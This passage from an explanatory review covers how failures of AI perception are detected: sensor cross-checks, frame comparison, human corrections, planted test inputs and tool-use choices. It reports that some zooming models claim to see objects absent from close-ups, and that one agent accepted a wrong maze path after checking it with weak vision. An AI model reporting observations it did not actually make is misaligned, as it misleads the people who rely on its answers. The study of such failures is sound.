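| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% |

The overall correlation between the two sensors' misses is about 0.4. Distance causes part of it, since faraway objects are hard for both sensors, but the misses also coincide more often than chance predicts within each distance band. A likely reason is that some objects are hidden behind others. Some of the misses may also be detections with badly placed boxes, because a detection counted only if it overlapped the real object enough.

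LiDAR found 42% of the objects that the camera missed, while the camera found only 22% of those that LiDAR missed. The camera was most useful for small objects. It alone found 16.8% of traffic cones, compared with 2.9% of trucks.

A car can make this comparison while it drives. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (2024) describes a check that compares the two sensors' lists of nearby objects and raises a flag if even one object has no match. This rule could raise many flags. In Cao and colleagues' data, 23.9% of the objects within 10 metres were found by only one of the two sensors. At that rate, a scene with five nearby objects would raise a flag 74% of the time if mismatches are independent. A mismatch also doesn't show which sensor is wrong, because one may have missed a real object or the other may have detected a phantom.

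Checking against a second source requires adding a second sensor, synchronizing it with the first, and deciding how to handle disagreements. The check can't reveal anything that both sensors miss.

### Comparing successive frames and views

A single camera can also supply a second source if it records the same object more than once. Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Failing to Learn*, used this to find cars that a detector had missed, without anyone labelling the images. They looked for two kinds of inconsistency:

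- Over time, a tracking program follows each detected car from frame to frame. If it expects a car where the detector reports nothing, the detector may have missed it.
- Between the two cameras of a stereo pair, the system uses the estimated shift between the images to transfer each detection from one to the other. If the detector found the car in only one image, it may have missed it in the other.

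Some of these candidates are false, for example because the tracker has drifted off the car. A small classifier therefore labels each candidate as true or false, using features such as its size, position and overlap with other detections. The team trained the whole system on images from a computer game and tested it on KITTI, a collection of real street scenes.

Average precision is 1 if the classifier ranks every real miss above every false candidate. With the most accurate detector tested, it was 0.94 for comparisons over time and 0.88 for stereo pairs, compared with 0.87 and 0.81 when the system simply flagged every inconsistency. Comparison over time found 1,335 errors and stereo comparison found 1,509, but only 493 errors appeared in both sets. The classifier needed 5 milliseconds per frame, so the check adds little computation once a car has the cameras and a tracker.

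The average precision of 0.94 covers only missed cars that led to an inconsistency, so it isn't the share of all missed cars that the system finds. A car that the detector misses in every frame and view produces no inconsistency. Ramanagopal and colleagues also point out that finding a car ten frames after it pulls out of a driveway may be too late to avoid a collision.

Using several frames doesn't always provide an independent source. *TRIM* (2026) describes a monitor that predicts missed objects from statistics of a LiDAR detector's internal activations. The monitor did better with a sequence of frames than with one. But every frame passes through the same detector, so the monitor still can't detect an object that never affects those statistics.

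### Learning from corrections

A person who can see what the system can't is another source of information. In *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018) introduced a method that uses a limited number of human corrections to identify where a system is likely to fail.

In the paper's example, a program learns to drive in a simulator that has no emergency vehicles. On a real road, it represents a street with an ambulance exactly as it represents one without, so it keeps driving when it should pull over. This is perceptual aliasing, but here it appears only after the program leaves the simulator. The paper defines a blind spot as an observation for which the program's chosen action is unacceptable in at least one of the real situations that look that way to the program.

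The method works as follows:

1. The program learns a policy in the simulator.
2. An expert who can see the full situation either demonstrates the task or watches the program and corrects it. Each piece of feedback becomes a label, "acceptable" or "unacceptable", on what the program observed at the time.
3. An algorithm called Dawid-Skene combines conflicting labels. It alternates between estimating which observations are blind spots and estimating how reliable the labels are, until the estimates settle.
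4. A classifier learns to predict blind spots among observations that nobody has labelled. Blind spots are rare, so the training data repeats them to balance the two groups.
5. When the predicted risk exceeds a threshold, the program asks the expert what to do.

A single correction proves that an observation is a blind spot, but even many acceptable outcomes don't prove that it is safe. If an ambulance is present in 5% of the situations that look alike to the program, there is a 36% chance that 20 labels in a row will all be "acceptable". Demonstrations are harder to interpret, because an expert who acts differently from the program may have chosen another good action.

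Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the method on two simple video games, with simulated experts in place of people. In a version of Flappy Bird, some pipes required the bird to fly low, but the program couldn't tell which. Without help, it scored an average of −316, and asking for help at every step raised its score to about 13. After learning from corrections by a lenient expert, it scored −125 while asking only 14% of the time. This is a large improvement for a modest amount of help, but the program still made many errors that hurt its score.

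The type of feedback mattered a lot. When the program learned from demonstrations that the expert had then reviewed, it scored −373, worse than with no help. A skilled expert avoids dangerous situations, so demonstrations contain little about the ones the program will get into by making mistakes.

The method also assumes that blind spots are associated with something the program can observe. For example, the program may not recognize ambulances but may detect that a vehicle is unusually large. Without such an association, the classifier can't generalize. It also can't separate two situations that look identical, so it asks for help whether or not there is an ambulance, and the expert has to tell it which is the case.

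*What's in the Black Box?* (2022) proposes that when a robot detects an object it missed in an earlier frame, it could work out which component failed and retrain on that example. This would save the expert's time, but like other comparisons between frames, it works only if the robot eventually detects the object.

### Planting known inputs

Feedback is too infrequent when the target is rare. Airport security has this problem because an officer who checks luggage may never encounter a bomb. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, as Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* The software adds pre-recorded X-ray images of weapons to the X-rays of some passengers' bags. Because the locations of these images are known, the software can measure how many each officer finds. Many countries require threat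 image projection, and airports also use it to identify officers who miss too many threats.

Planted inputs measure the hit rate, which determines how far a negative result can be trusted. One missed test can reveal a total failure to detect an input, but small error rates take more tests to find. For example, a security officer who misses 5% of threats would still pass 60 tests in a row about 5% of the time.

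A test with a planted image checks only the steps after the image is added. Threat image projection adds the weapon after the scanner has taken its picture, so it tests the officer and not the scanner. It would not reveal that the scanner barely registers weapons made of a certain material. Similarly, a company checking whether its document service loses decimal points has to upload a full-sized test page, because a test image added after the resize would miss the fault.

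*Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on models that zoom in on parts of a picture. When a model asked for its first close-up, the researchers replaced the result with either a picture of the object it was looking for or a random part of the image without that object. They then checked whether the model's next statement matched what it had received.

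| Model | Object absent, but model reports seeing it | Object present, but model reports not seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 98.8% | 1.6% |
| PixelReasoner | 56.9% | 2.3% |
| CodeV | 0.7% | 87.9% |
| FaithTwI (the researchers' model) | 2.2% | 8.7% |

DeepEyes would have scored nearly perfectly on a test that planted only real objects, because it reported seeing the object almost regardless of what the picture showed. CodeV would also have scored nearly perfectly on a test that planted only empty close-ups. A useful set of planted inputs therefore needs both.

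When the researchers repeated DeepEyes' training, the problem grew worse. Its rate of reporting absent objects rose from 51.7% to 100%, while its accuracy without zooming rose from 71.9% to 83.3%. They suggest that the model could answer more and more of the training questions without the close-ups, so training did not reward reading them. FaithTwI trained mostly on questions where the correct close-up improved the answer, and its better results fit this explanation.

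Planted inputs can be easier to detect than real failures. When FaithTwI's own close-ups missed the object, it wrongly reported seeing the object 18.2% of the time, compared with 2.2% for planted close-ups. A close-up that just misses its target probably looks more plausible than a random part of the picture. Planted inputs can also contain artefacts. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that planted threats sometimes look unrealistic, which could make the tests less effective. When Zhao and colleagues hid objects to create unanswerable training questions, they made the same edits to irrelevant parts of other pictures so the model couldn't simply learn to recognize editing.

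Planting inputs takes up some of the system's time, and someone has to make sure nobody acts on the fake results. The main limitation of this method is that it can reveal only the kinds of failure that someone thought to test for.

### Taking a closer look

Zooming in can recover detail that shrinking destroyed if the software cuts the close-up from the original file. In the earlier example of the medicine label, a 336 × 336 close-up of the dose cut from the original photo keeps the decimal point at its full width of 4 pixels. But the close-up covers only a thirty-sixth of the photo, so inspecting the whole photo at this resolution would take 36 close-ups.

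If the model already received the full detail, a close-up adds no information, though it may make the detail easier to use. *Zooming without Zooming* (2026) argues that zooming is usually unnecessary because training on full-resolution images can teach a model to find the same details in one look. A close-up also can't show anything the camera didn't record, such as the back of a box. To see that, a robot has to move its camera or the box.

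Models often make errors even after zooming in on the right part of a picture. *ViRA* (2026) examined the errors of a 9-billion-parameter model that can zoom in on very large photos. When the model first received the photo at one megapixel, 78% of its errors came after a close-up had covered the object, and 21% occurred because no close-up covered it. The model zoomed only once in 94% of its attempts, so it rarely corrected a badly placed close-up.

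People also make both kinds of mistake. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) cites research on chest X-rays in which radiologists never looked directly at about 30% of the nodules they missed.

Zhang and colleagues built a test of 85 questions that require looking at a picture repeatedly, such as following a rope through a tangle or comparing many small shapes. Three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5, the best of six leading models from mid-2026, scored 10.6% without tools. Raising its reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting made each question cost nearly a hundred times as much but improved accuracy by only about 8 percentage points. On tasks that asked for differences between two panels, GPT-5.5 missed every difference at its three highest settings and never reported a false one. It had apparently defaulted to answering that the panels were the same.

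A clearly legible "15" gives the model no reason to zoom in and look again, so the check has to be routine for every dose.

### Do models use a tool when they need one?

A program can read the raw input directly. To count the r's in "strawberry", a model can write a line of code containing the word, because the word's tokens decode into its exact letters. This takes very little compute, but it only happens if the model starts the check.

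Early evidence showed that models often don't check their answers against a second source. *Steering Large Language Models between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning* (Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues, 2024) uses the strawberry question as an example that GPT-4o got wrong by itself but solved when told to use code. In the paper's multiplication experiments, GPT-4o calculated small products by itself and used code for very large ones, and got both right. It made its mistakes on mid-sized products, which it still calculated by itself. GPT-4o mini and the older GPT-3.5 switched to code at smaller sizes and made no mistakes.

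Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured this choice more systematically in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*. They counted a model as needing a tool for a question if it failed at least once in ten attempts without one. Then they offered the model a calculator for arithmetic or a search engine for factual questions.

Four small open models made the wrong choice on 26.5–54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8–41.8% of the factual questions. Llama 3.1 8B skipped the calculator on 74% of the problems where it needed one. Qwen3-8B skipped it on only 24% of such problems, but used it on 45% of those it could solve alone. The standard is strict, because skipping the calculator usually does no harm on a problem the model gets right nine times out of ten.

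Probes could often detect from the hidden states whether the model needed a tool, even when the model made the wrong choice. Cheng and colleagues used a probe to force or block the tool call, which reduced Qwen3-8B's wrong choices from 42% to 9% in arithmetic, but only from 30% to 20% on factual questions. They suggest that the need for a tool is easier to detect in arithmetic because harder problems look harder. If so, the method may work less well for counting letters, because a question about a short, common word looks easy.

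Telling a model to use tools less often is a poor solution. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that six open models used tools too much by default. Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Telling models that tools were expensive reduced necessary calls as well as unnecessary ones. For one Qwen model, each call skipped on a hard task reduced accuracy about two and a half times as much as each call skipped on an easy task.

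Models that can zoom are similarly poor at judging when to do so. DeepEyes, PixelReasoner and CodeV zoomed in on more than 94% of questions, but this raised their accuracy by at most 3 percentage points and sometimes lowered it. *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum* (2026) reports that two such models almost always zoomed even when the object filled the whole picture. A small penalty for each use made one of them stop zooming entirely.

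Among the five newer models tested in *OpenVLHarness* (2026), zooming makes up 20% of tool calls by GPT-6 Sol, 18% by GPT-6 Astra, and 5–9% by the other three. These shares don't show whether the models zoomed in on the pictures that required it.

Even a model that chooses the right tool may not notice when the tool fails. Zhang and colleagues also gave their visual test to three agents that could write and run their own image-analysis code. Claude Fable 5 solved 50.6% of the questions, GPT-5.5 37.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 24.7%. The agents took 12 to 15 minutes per question and cost $2.74 to $7.63, while people needed about half a minute.

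One agent used code to find a path through a maze in a photo because its own vision was too weak for the task. The code read the raw pixels but misclassified a shadowed hedge as an open corridor and traced a path through it. The agent then checked the path drawn over the maze with the same weak vision and accepted it, although a person could have seen the mistake at a glance.
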